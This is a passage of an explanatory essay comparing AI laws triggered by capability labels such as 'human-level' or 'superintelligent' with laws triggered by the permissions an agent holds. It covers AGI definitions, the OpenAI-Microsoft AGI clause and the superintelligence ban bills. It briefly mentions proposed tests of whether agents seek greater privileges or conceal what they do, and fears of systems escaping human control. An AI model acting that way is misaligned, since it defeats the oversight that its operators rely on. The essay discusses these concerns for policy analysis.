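# AI rules triggered by "human-level" or "superintelligent" capability, compared with rules triggered by permissions

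## The two kinds of rule and the argument for preferring permissions

A law on advanced artificial intelligence has to specify which systems or companies it covers. It does so by naming a fact that makes its duties apply. Lawyers call that fact a trigger, and most fields of regulation use them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which advises the state on regulating the most capable AI models, gives two examples from the United States. A business with less than $500,000 in yearly revenue can be exempt from certain record-keeping duties under labour law, and a bank with $250 billion in assets is supervised more closely by the Federal Reserve.

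An AI rule can be triggered by a capability threshold, which is a level of ability. A bill might cover any system that performs as well as people do ("human-level"), or one that far exceeds them across most mental work ("superintelligent"). A rule can instead be triggered by permissions, meaning what a system is allowed to do where it runs, such as open a protected database, execute program code or start a payment.

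Legislators can also use other triggers. Several laws use the number of computing operations that went into training a model, and *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating any company that spends more than a set sum on AI research, regardless of its models. The right option depends on context. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Aspen Digital, 2026), a handbook for people who draft such laws, treats even the definition of "AI" as a context-dependent choice that greatly affects a law's scope and enforcement.

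### Models, systems and agents

Abilities and permissions tend to belong to different things, though people commonly call all of them "an AI". A furniture shop, for example, might use AI to deal with its customers' e-mail. The model is the trained network, a very large file of numbers together with the design by which a computer combines them to turn one text into another. On its own it does nothing. The system is the product that a supplier builds around the model, with a window where a clerk pastes in a complaint, standing instructions about tone, a filter for abusive language and a screen that shows the draft reply. If the supplier also connects the system to tools, so that it looks up the order, sends the reply and books the refund without a clerk, the shop has an agent.

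These distinctions are less clear in law than in the shop example. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found no clear, consistent distinction between a model and a system. They counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model". Many of the model definitions were vague or depended on the definition of a system. Their proposal matches the shop example in that a model consists of trained parameters and architecture, while a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface. The EU AI Act similarly treats models as essential components of systems, but not as systems on their own. It does not define "agent". The European Commission advises that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count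 as an AI system, but it gives no more exact guidance.

Where a court draws the line between a model and the application built on it can decide who is liable. Sun and colleagues describe the AlienChat case in China, where a court convicted an application's developers of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model, because components they had added at the system level had led the model to produce the material.

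The shop's supplier could use the same model in two very different products, a drafting tool with no access to anything and an agent with power over refunds. A capability threshold based only on the model would cover both products or neither, whereas a permission trigger could cover only the agent. This contrast is a little too simple because, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, what a product can do depends more and more on the software around the model and on how much computing power it uses while answering.

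### Permissions

Suppose the shop also runs an office assistant program that may read the customer database but not change it. The database administrator sets this up by creating an account for the program with the right to read but not write. When the program requests a customer's address, the database software checks the account and returns the address. When the program sends a command to change the address, the database software rejects it, however well the command is phrased. The permission is set outside the model, so it holds regardless of how capable the model is. Even a poor model could wreck the records in an afternoon if it had the right to write. Administrators can also set much more specific permissions. TechRadar's *Before we power businesses with AI agents* describes an agent that may prepare a payment but not approve it, and one that may order from named suppliers up to a fixed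 amount, with rights that lapse after a single transaction or a working day. Security engineers use the term "least privilege" for granting a program only the permissions its task needs.

### Tsipursky's argument

In September 2026 Gleb Tsipursky argued in a short opinion article for Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, that AI law should be based on permissions. He is a behavioural scientist who runs a consultancy and advises organisations on adopting AI. His article responded to Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill in the US Congress, and to a cyberattack in which AI agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

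Tsipursky wants safeguards to rise with authority. An assistant that summarises a memo would face a light regime. An agent that can log in to production systems (the live systems a business runs on), write and execute code, make purchases or change infrastructure would face a heavy one, with isolated environments, limited credentials, human approval for high-impact actions, strict logs and a reliable means of shutting it down. The reasoning behind this takes him only a few sentences. Spelled out, it has six premises, and the last of them is implicit:

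1. A trigger that rests on "human-level" performance or on a benchmark score (a result on a standard set of test tasks) needs a definition, and people will dispute the definition.
2. Companies go on deploying systems while the dispute lasts.
3. Whether a system holds a given permission is a yes-or-no fact.
4. People can observe that fact, and more easily than they can observe a level of intelligence.
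5. Regulators can therefore write clear duties around it.
6. The harm that agents do passes through the permissions they hold.

The complaint that disputed definitions cause delay applies only to capability thresholds. If it is right, a legislature has reason to look for another trigger, but a count of training operations or a company's research budget might serve as well as a permission. The case for permissions in particular rests on the claims that they are yes-or-no facts, open to view and easy to write duties around. Those claims show only that permissions are convenient to regulate, and a clear law can still do nothing to prevent harm. The case therefore also needs the premise that AI systems do harm through the permissions they hold. Tsipursky comes nearest to stating this when he writes that agents with enough access and freedom "can turn capability into action".

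Tsipursky complicated that premise later the same month in *AI Infrastructure Needs Authority Budgets Before Agents Get the Keys*, where he warns that a system which combines credentials, tools and information across several agents can have more "effective authority than any one permission screen suggests". Effective authority is everything a system can bring about, including indirectly through other programs or people. If it can exceed the listed permissions, inspecting those permissions may not show what matters for safety. This is probably the most serious difficulty for his own argument.

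The same article makes the proposal more specific with an "authority budget", the most power an agent can exercise before a human must approve. An agent that helps to manage a broadband network might read measurements and recommend changes, but it could not alter routing, reset credentials or spend money without explicit approval. In November, Tsipursky's *A Democracy That Uses AI Agents Needs Permission Receipts* introduced a companion idea, the "permission receipt". This is a one-page document that lists what an agent can read and change, whom it can contact, how much it can spend, when its credentials expire and which actions need a named person's approval. Tsipursky adds that these limits have to operate in software and not only in a policy memo. This matters for the claim that a permission is a yes-or-no fact, because an instruction in a staff handbook that the agent should leave the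 payroll alone does not determine whether the payroll software will let it in.

Tsipursky does not oppose a ban on superintelligence. He calls the permission rules an added layer, more immediate and more enforceable, and says Congress should still consider whether to allow systems that people may be unable to control. He also still supports measuring what models can do. In the Common Dreams article, he calls for mandatory reports of serious incidents and for independent tests, before deployment, of whether agents seek greater privileges or conceal what they are doing. In his article on authority budgets, he goes further and says the mandatory capability-based safety requirements that OpenAI had called for should be part of a regulatory floor. He therefore does not claim that permission rules could replace capability thresholds, though someone who accepted all six premises might be tempted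 to.

His line of work is relevant to what he emphasizes. He says he wants AI to be adopted faster, and rules graded by permissions would let a company roll out a writing assistant widely with few checks. That is no reason to reject his premises, which concern software and law and can be examined by anyone.

### Rules and standards

Legal scholars were debating a similar question, the choice between rules and standards, long before anyone proposed a law on AI agents. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) sets out the distinction in economic terms. With a rule, the lawmaker fixes the content before anyone acts, for example by banning driving above 90 kilometres an hour. With a standard, the lawmaker names a general quality, for example by banning driving at an unreasonable speed, and a judge or official decides afterwards what it means. Rules typically cost more to create, because somebody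 has to choose the number. Standards tend to cost more to apply, both for the people who must guess what a court will think and for the court. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to conform to a rule when they can work out at low cost what it requires of them. A rule is therefore worth its drafting cost when the same question comes up often, as it would if thousands of businesses each had to decide whether their agents fell under a law.

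Capability thresholds and permission triggers can each be written as a rule or a standard. "Human-level", in a statute that names no test, is a standard, but a legislature could turn it into a rule, perhaps a bad one, by defining it as a score above 80% on a named examination. "May start a payment without human approval" looks much more like a rule. However, a law requiring every agent to hold only the permissions its task needs would make least privilege a standard, since somebody would have to decide after the event what the task had needed. Kaplow's analysis, which favours rules where the cases are many, therefore doesn't always favour permissions in those cases. Part of Tsipursky's case against "human-level" is likewise a case against vague words, and better drafting might answer it. His objection to benchmark scores has to rest on something else, such as disagreement over which benchmark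 to use and what it measures.

Precise wording has its own drawbacks. Diver's 1983 article, *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, compares three rules an official could use to decide when airline pilots must stop flying. The first bars everyone past their sixtieth birthday. The second bars anyone who poses an "unreasonable risk" of an accident. The third uses tables of disqualifying combinations of age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other factors. Diver judges the rules by three qualities: transparency (the words have a settled meaning for the people who use them), accessibility (those people can apply the rule without great effort) and congruence (the results match the purpose). The age limit is perfectly transparent, but it grounds many pilots who should keep flying and may let some fly who should not. The "unreasonable risk" rule is close to the purpose, but two examiners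 may interpret it differently. The tables may sort pilots accurately, but applying them takes a great deal of work.

Adding exceptions to an age limit of sixty for pilots doesn't resolve the trade-off between clarity and accuracy. An exemption for "reasonably healthy" pilots makes the rule vague again, while an exemption for those who can lift a certain weight is clear but irrelevant to whether they can fly safely. Diver's extreme case is a ban on pilots whose surnames end in a vowel, which would be easy to apply but impossible to justify. A rule triggered by an AI system's permissions has much of the clarity of the age limit. Whether it is as poorly targeted depends on how much of the harm from AI occurs through the permissions systems are given.

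### Five tests for a trigger

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) list the features that they think make a count of training operations a good first filter. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* discusses when a quantity becomes known, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it. These criteria overlap, and they reduce to five tests for a legal trigger, which apply to both capability thresholds and permissions: the trigger should be definable, observable, provable, possible to apply before the harm occurs, and hard to game.

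The Institute for Law & AI observes in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* that nobody can enforce or obey a rule about a class of products without some way to tell whether a given product belongs to the class. This can be difficult even for ordinary products. In 2010 the US Department of Energy defined a "small electric motor" as one with between 0.25 and 3 horsepower, and a manufacturers' association sued, arguing that a motor of more than one horsepower is not small. The two sides agreed on what a horsepower was but not on what counted as small. The court found the statute ambiguous, and the department won in 2011.

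A fact is observable if an informed party can see it, and verifiable if someone can prove it to a regulator or a court. The engineer who set up the shop's agent knows which accounts it can use, but an outside inspector may know only what the shop chooses to show. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites an earlier New York AI law as a warning. If the regulated company alone decides whether the law covers it, the result can be widespread "null compliance", in which companies do nothing and outsiders cannot tell whether they are exempt or breaking the law.

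The duties a law can impose depend on when a developer can tell that the law applies. The same report notes that a developer can estimate training operations before training begins, while test results are available only once a model exists and effects on the public only after release. A duty to take care over training data is of little use if the company learns that the law covers it only after the product is on sale. Permissions have an advantage in principle, because someone has to grant them before the agent can use them, and a law could require checks at that point. But that is too late for any duty about how a company trains its model.

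The experts disagree most openly about how easily companies can game a trigger. Heim and Koessler consider a count of training operations fairly hard to game, because a company that cuts operations to stay under a limit will generally end up with a weaker model and so, they argue, a less risky one. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply, in effect, that there are many defensible ways to count the operations, and that companies will have an incentive to choose the count that keeps them just below the limit. How well a permission trigger resists gaming depends on what a company gives up by rearranging its software so that no single agent holds the regulated permission while the product as a whole does the same work. If the company gives up very little, the trigger is weak however clearly the statute defines it.

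Tsipursky's premises directly address the tests of definition and observation. They do not show that a regulator could prove what permissions an agent held, or that a company could not rearrange those permissions to avoid the rule. Both are necessary to get from "easier to observe" to "clear obligations". Heim and Koessler also ask that a trigger track risk, which is close to what Diver means by congruence. None of the five tests covers this, and the ban on surnames ending in a vowel, for example, would pass most of them. Whether permissions meet this further requirement depends entirely on the premise that Tsipursky left unstated.

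## What "human-level" means, and what happens when money or duties depend on the label

Tsipursky's first premise is that people will dispute any definition of "human-level". Many definitions exist, and they conflict, largely because the phrase doesn't specify how to compare a machine with people. Whoever writes a definition has to decide which people, which tasks, how many of them, with what tools and time, and whether the machine must equal the people or beat them. Changing any one of these choices can change whether the same machine counts as human-level.

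### The choices inside the phrase

A program that translates Portuguese badly still does better than the median American adult, who can't read Portuguese, but worse than a professional translator. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) observe that "humans" in AI companies' definitions could mean the best person at each task, a person picked at random, or an average over everybody. Some discussions seem to compare the machine with all of humanity combined.

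*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, giving both the same tasks, instructions and access to tools. The paper justifies the schooling requirement by arguing that many abilities that matter in practice develop fully only in adulthood and through education. The requirement is sensible, but it excludes many adults whom most people would count as having human-level intelligence.

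A test that looks neutral can also depend on which people it counts. ARC Prize, an organisation that builds puzzle tests for AI, had about 500 members of the public play a set of small video games with no instructions. The "human baseline" for each level is the median number of moves among the players who completed it. This excludes players who gave up, so an AI has to match the median finisher, who is probably somewhat better than the median person.

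ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also shows how much the conditions matter. Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September 2026, had a best score of 62.7% on the games when ARC Prize's standard software let it carry forward only the notes it wrote. Its best score was 99.9% with software that preserved its internal reasoning between moves. A developer could say that either setup gives the machine and the people "the same conditions". People keep their memories between moves, which is a reason to use the second setup, but the first allows a fair comparison between models from different companies. The phrase also doesn't specify whether costs must be similar. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, while the 99.9% run cost nearly $19,000 for a whole set of games.

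It is just as unclear which tasks should count. Fletcher and Khan note that Google's search engine has recalled facts better than any person for at least a decade, and nobody calls it AGI. They quote Google's definition of AGI, which covers "most cognitive tasks", and a Microsoft description that covers all tasks. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, would count jobs instead. He prefers the term "transformative AI", and would apply it once an AI could get hired for half of all jobs, weighted by pay, without the employer noticing that it is an AI.

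### The main definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains what is probably the most influential definition. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Kolt's *Superintelligence and Law*, 2026). The word "outperform" excludes systems that only match humans. "Economically valuable work" includes roofing and nursing, which a program without a body can't do, though "most" may leave room to ignore them. Whether a system is "highly autonomous" depends partly on how people use it. A capable model that may act only after a clerk approves each step is not autonomous, however well it would perform alone. So even this definition, which is based on ability, includes something close to a permission.

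In 2023 Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale, "Levels of AGI", to replace the single threshold. It rates how well a system performs separately from how wide a range of tasks it covers. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such criteria, a "Competent" system performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and the next level requires the 99th. The top level, "Superhuman", requires a system to outperform everyone. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) place systems of about 2024 only at the lower "Emerging" level of AGI. They object that the scale treats breadth as a simple choice between "narrow" and "general", and they propose five degrees of breadth instead. A legislature that adopted either scheme would still have to choose the level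 at which its rules apply.

The most detailed attempt is by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a "well-educated adult". To test for it they borrowed the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of mental abilities that psychologists drew from about a century of results on human tests. The map gives them ten domains:

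- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- long-term memory storage
- long-term memory retrieval
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Each domain is worth 10% of the total, divided among narrower abilities, such as deduction (2%) and induction (4%). A system that scores 100% counts as AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero in long-term memory storage, which covers abilities such as recalling the name of a person the user introduced the day before.

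In August 2026, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition still listed scores for only these two models, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, a November 2026 paper, still relied on the 2025 table. So the definition with the most exact scoring has no official score for any leading model of late 2026, and GPT-5's 57% is a poor guide to what those models can do. Anyone may grade a newer model, because Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and let graders choose the tests. They expect different graders to arrive at different totals.

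The total also depends on how one combines the ten domains. Hendrycks and colleagues add them up, so strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the score with a variable exponent, so that weak domains can weigh more heavily. The usual method is to write each domain's score as a fraction, raise it to a power *p*, take the average, and raise that average to the power 1/*p*. With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 gets its 57%; with *p* = ½ it gets 49%. As *p* approaches zero, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten fractions together, so GPT-5's zero for memory storage brings the whole score to zero. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, uses a weighted geometric mean for a rival index of ten abilities to penalise lopsided systems.

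Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall and still have a form of "amnesia", so they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. That is good advice for researchers, but a legal trigger has to turn the profile into a yes or a no.

"Well-educated adult" is also less clear than it looks. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% stands for someone who has mastered every tested area, not someone with a college degree. Many graduates would presumably lose marks on musical rhythm or on rotating shapes in their heads. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which grades definitions of AGI by how well they could settle a dispute, gives this definition high marks for naming its reference group, but notes that it doesn't state whether performing well when prompted is enough.

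Two founders of DeepMind have set very different thresholds for human-level AI. Shane Legg uses "Minimal AGI" for an agent that can do the kinds of mental work that people can typically do, and in November 2026 Digg reported that he put the chance of it before 2028 at over 50%. Demis Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and almost every person would fail the test he proposed for it. The test, as the Free Press Journal reported in October 2026, is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

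In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, who have strong records in prediction, when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Among those who assumed it would come this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Some of the gap between those dates and Legg's must be real disagreement about the pace of progress, but much of it probably comes from the institute's stricter standard.

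| Definition | Compared with | Tasks | How many | Equal or beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | "humans" | economically valuable work | most | beat |
| Levels of AGI, "Competent" | median skilled adult | a wide range | most | equal |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | well-educated adult | ten cognitive domains | all | equal |
| Legg, "Minimal AGI" | typical person | cognitive tasks | all that people can typically do | equal |
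| Hassabis | the full human range | cognitive abilities | all | equal |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 90th-percentile professional | mainly non-physical occupations | every one | beat |
| ARC Prize | "a human" | learning new skills | any | equal |

### A worked example

Suppose a model is tested in ten domains and beats the median adult in nine of them, the median professional in six and the best expert in three. Whether it is "human-level" depends on the reference group and on how many domains the definition covers.

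| | Most domains (at least 6) | Nearly all (at least 9) | All 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median adult | yes | yes | no |
| Median professional | yes | no | no |
| Best expert | no | no | no |

The answer is yes in three cells and no in six, for the same model on the same day. Small changes in method could also reverse some of these answers. The model beats the median professional in six of ten domains, so it passes the "most domains" test by a single domain. If the evaluator split one domain where it loses, such as visual processing, into still images, video and spatial reasoning, the model might win only six of twelve, which is not most. If the six domains where it beats professionals account for 45% of wages, it wins most of the domains but not most of the economically valuable work. And if the model exactly ties with the median adult in the tenth domain, it at least matches that adult in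 every domain but beats them in only nine.

A legislature could write one cell into law, which would answer the complaint that the term is vague and would be a rule in Kaplow's sense. It would be harder to explain why the law should care about that cell, since the three domains in which the model beats the best expert could be music, arithmetic and chess, or they could include virology and computer intrusion. Hendrycks and colleagues define "Pandemic AI" and "Cyberwarfare AI" separately from AGI and warn that such systems could arrive first. A law that applied only once the imaginary model won in all ten domains could fail to cover the dangerous ones for years.

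### Who says AI has reached the level

People have been applying these definitions to an actual product since September 2026. At a briefing for the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Brockman personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. But Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the company made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" days earlier.

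Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the head of chip maker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. He had already said so in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent industry critic, replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* with Hendrycks and others. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* complains that he has since moved to ten other requirements, which he had set out in a bet, and that several of them look more like superintelligence.

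Forrester, a research firm that advises businesses, published its own definition of AGI in August 2025 and applied it to Astra a year later. Its criteria are self-learning, collaboration and tool-building, and Forrester concluded that Astra only just qualifies. But to reach the first of Forrester's four stages, "competent AGI", a system only has to work effectively within a specific domain under close supervision. That is nearly the opposite of the "highly autonomous" system in OpenAI's charter. Forrester and Brockman mean different things when they say that AGI is here.

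ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of the levels in ARC Prize's games, but ARC Prize declines to call it AGI because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and much of the real world has neither.

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a *Nature* commentary by Chen, Belkin and colleagues published in February 2026, well before Astra, argued that by reasonable standards it already did. As Johnson describes the argument for the University of California, they set out tiers of evidence instead of a single test. The first tier is ordinary conversation and literacy, and the second is expert work, such as gold-medal results in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. They judged that leading models had met both. They did not require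 the third tier, revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve. Only four months earlier, Hendrycks and colleagues had put GPT-5 barely past halfway to human level. Models improved in between, but most of the gap probably comes from the different definitions. For example, a system that retains nothing from one day to the next fails Hendrycks's definition but may meet Chen and Belkin's.

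None of this changed anyone's legal duties. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the US government review of the model was voluntary and that Europe had no check before release. If a statute had placed heavy duties on AGI developers, Brockman's remark would have been an admission that they applied to OpenAI, and the company's lawyers would probably have stopped him from making it. Companies announce AGI freely while doing so is good advertising, but they will probably adopt more demanding definitions once the label starts to cost them money.

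### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, a lot of money depended on the label. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, and under their contract it could lose rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. The contract became public as an exhibit when Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman went to trial. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, found that its definition of AGI matched the one in OpenAI's charter almost word for word.

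Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that this had caused tension because Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion, feared that OpenAI might declare AGI prematurely. Musk also had an interest in the answer, and Fletcher and Khan describe court filings in which he claimed that GPT-4 was already a form of AGI. GPT-4 later scored 27% under the Hendrycks definition.

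According to leaked documents, the two companies had also agreed on a numerical test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate $100 billion in profit. This looks much more like a rule, since accountants can count profit. Yet Fletcher and Khan ask how anyone would tell that the AI had generated the money, and whether ordinary product sales would count. If they would, OpenAI could reach "AGI" by selling subscriptions for long enough. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. In Diver's terms, the profit test made the definition of AGI more transparent but less congruent with its purpose.

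In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. They also made less of their deal depend on AGI. Microsoft's licence to models and products would run through 2032 whether or not AGI arrived. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first, PPC Land reported at the time. OpenAI announced that revenue sharing would also continue until the panel verified AGI, so a finding by the panel could have ended an arrangement under which OpenAI reportedly paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue.

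The panel provision lasted six months. On February 27, 2026, the companies said in a joint statement, quoted in the programmer Simon Willison's history of the clause, that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. On April 27 they replaced the arrangement. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft kept its licence through 2032 but lost exclusivity. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) reports that the panel no longer exists and that OpenAI has no duty to announce AGI. Brockman's remark four months later welcoming reporters to the AGI era had no effect on the contract.

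This history is decent evidence for Tsipursky's first premise. Two rich companies with good lawyers and strong reasons to be exact began with a phrase, reportedly tried a sum of money, appointed a panel and then settled on dates. It is weaker evidence that a capability label can't work. OpenAI never formally declared AGI, so the clause was never tested. The companies also had other reasons to renegotiate. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* relays a report that the immediate cause was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud. Dates also suited the companies because their dispute was about money, which they could divide by date. Dates wouldn't suit a safety law, because a model doesn't become dangerous on a schedule agreed in advance.

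### Product names

Listing products by name instead of defining a capability level would fail, because the same model can be released as more than one product. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model, according to its announcement. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is for organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research, which have to apply for it.

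A law that named only Mythos would not cover the same trained network under its other name, and even one that listed both names would soon need updating. The previous versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, came out only days before Astra, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*. A list that named those versions would have been out of date in about ten weeks.

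Someone who stole the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) would get the same thing whether the file was labeled Fable or Mythos, so a rule about protecting weights should treat the two alike. A member of the public who asks for help with a cyberattack meets different safeguards on each, so a rule about public access might treat them differently. A permission trigger wouldn't necessarily distinguish them, because the furniture shop could run its refund agent on either one with the same permissions, including the same accounts and spending limit.

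### Letting a named body decide

Defenders of capability thresholds can fairly reply that the law is full of contested words, which work because somebody has the authority to settle what they mean. The dispute over "small" electric motors, for example, ended for legal purposes once a court upheld the Department of Energy's figure. Congress could likewise authorize an agency or panel to decide whether a model is "human-level." Companies would then know which models the law covered, even if Chen and Marcus still disagreed.

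The reply also weakens Tsipursky's second premise, that companies go on deploying while the dispute lasts, because the statute can determine whether they may. A law could give the body ninety days to decide and treat a model as covered until it does. Delay would then hurt the company rather than the public, although it would also hold back some harmless products.

But if Congress gave the body no criteria, its members would have to make the five choices themselves. If the appointing official chose Chen and the others who wrote the *Nature* commentary, the panel would probably have found human-level AI in February 2026. A panel of people who agreed with Marcus would still be saying no in September. TBPN Digest's *Microsoft and OpenAI restructure their partnership* (2025) noted the same weakness in the companies' own panel, since they had not specified who would sit on it. Congress would do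 better to set the reference group, the tasks, the share and the conditions itself, and leave the body to apply them to each model. Even then, the body would depend on tests, which can go wrong in several ways.

Timing is harder to fix, because a panel's finding, like a grant of permissions, comes too late for duties about how a company trains its model. A named body can end a dispute about "human-level", but it has to do so for each model, and leading companies now release new models every few months. A permission rule could need far fewer hearings if a company can usually tell from its own settings whether its agent may start a payment.

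## Bills that define superintelligence

Members of the US Congress and the British Parliament have proposed outright bans on superintelligence, so they have had to define it. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, links the bills in both countries to growing fears that powerful systems will escape human control. The bills use three types of definition. Comparative definitions cover systems that outperform people. Outcome definitions cover systems able to cause some disaster, such as the overthrow of a government. Precursor definitions list narrower abilities that the drafters see as steps towards superintelligence, such as automating AI research.

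The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the bill that prompted Tsipursky's article, uses all three. Senator Bernie Sanders announced it on September 3, 2026, and he and Representative Greg Casar introduced it on September 23. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. It was still in committee in November, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

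### Comparison with people

The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, summarised their definition in a one-page document on September 3 and again, with different wording, in a press release on September 23. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints the press release.

| September 3 | September 23 | Systems that the change leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "match or exceed" human performance | "exceeds" | those that only equal people |
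| "a broad range of" | "most" | those that win in many areas, but in fewer than half |
| "domains or tasks" | "domains" | those that win most tasks but lose most domains |
| "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" | no such phrase | those a small change away from the threshold |

Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that people generally use "superintelligence" for something beyond AGI, but a ban on systems that "match" people would treat the two as the same thing. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) points out that Sanders announced the bill on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which Brockman said might qualify as AGI. If Brockman was right, the ban would have covered a product that went on sale that day.

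The September 23 wording, which changes "match or exceed" to "exceeds", could exclude weaker meanings of AGI, such as Legg's. It would probably still cover AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it, because a system that outperformed people at most economically valuable work would probably also exceed human performance across most domains. A company that declared AGI under the charter would come close to admitting that it had built superintelligence under the bill.

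The change from "a broad range" to "most" replaces a vague amount with a fraction, which is an improvement only if people agree on what to count. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill covers systems that beat people in "most domains or tasks", so it keeps the word "tasks", which the press release dropped. Law and accountancy are single domains, but each contains hundreds of tasks. A model could beat people at most of the tasks on a long list because it is good at the many small ones, such as summarising a document or correcting a formula, and still lose to them in most domains. A prosecutor would therefore want to count tasks, while the defence would want to count domains. American courts often resolve a real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, so the words "or tasks" might not help the prosecutor much.

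Without the phrase about easy modification, a company could train a superintelligent model, add a filter that makes it refuse most questions, and argue that the product does nothing unusual. But the phrase needs a limit, since "easily" could mean an afternoon's work by a student or a month's work by the company that built the model.

Neither summary specifies which people the system must outperform. The hypothetical model that outperforms the median adult in nine of ten domains and the best expert in three would be banned if the comparison is with the median adult, but legal if it is with the best expert. This is also true under the narrower September 23 wording. The choice of comparison group therefore affects what is banned more than the sponsors' edits do.

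A year earlier, two other senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, had included autonomy in their definition. According to Congress Docket's summary, their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 (S. 2938) defines artificial superintelligence as AI that enables both long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance. This definition would exclude a model that answers any question better than an expert but stops once it has answered. However, whether a model meets the autonomy condition depends partly on how people use it, as with "highly autonomous" in OpenAI's charter.

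The definition also has much milder consequences in that bill, which would set up a federal testing programme and would not ban superintelligence. According to the text on Congress.wiki, the programme would help Congress determine whether AI systems could reach superintelligence or escape human control. It would also develop options for preventing this, including nationalisation. Developers of "advanced" systems, which the bill defines by training compute, would have to take part. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists a fine of at least $1 million a day for deploying such a system without complying. An official who misjudges the meaning of "superintelligence" might waste some research money under this bill, but could send someone to prison under the Sanders-Casar bill.

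### Power over humanity

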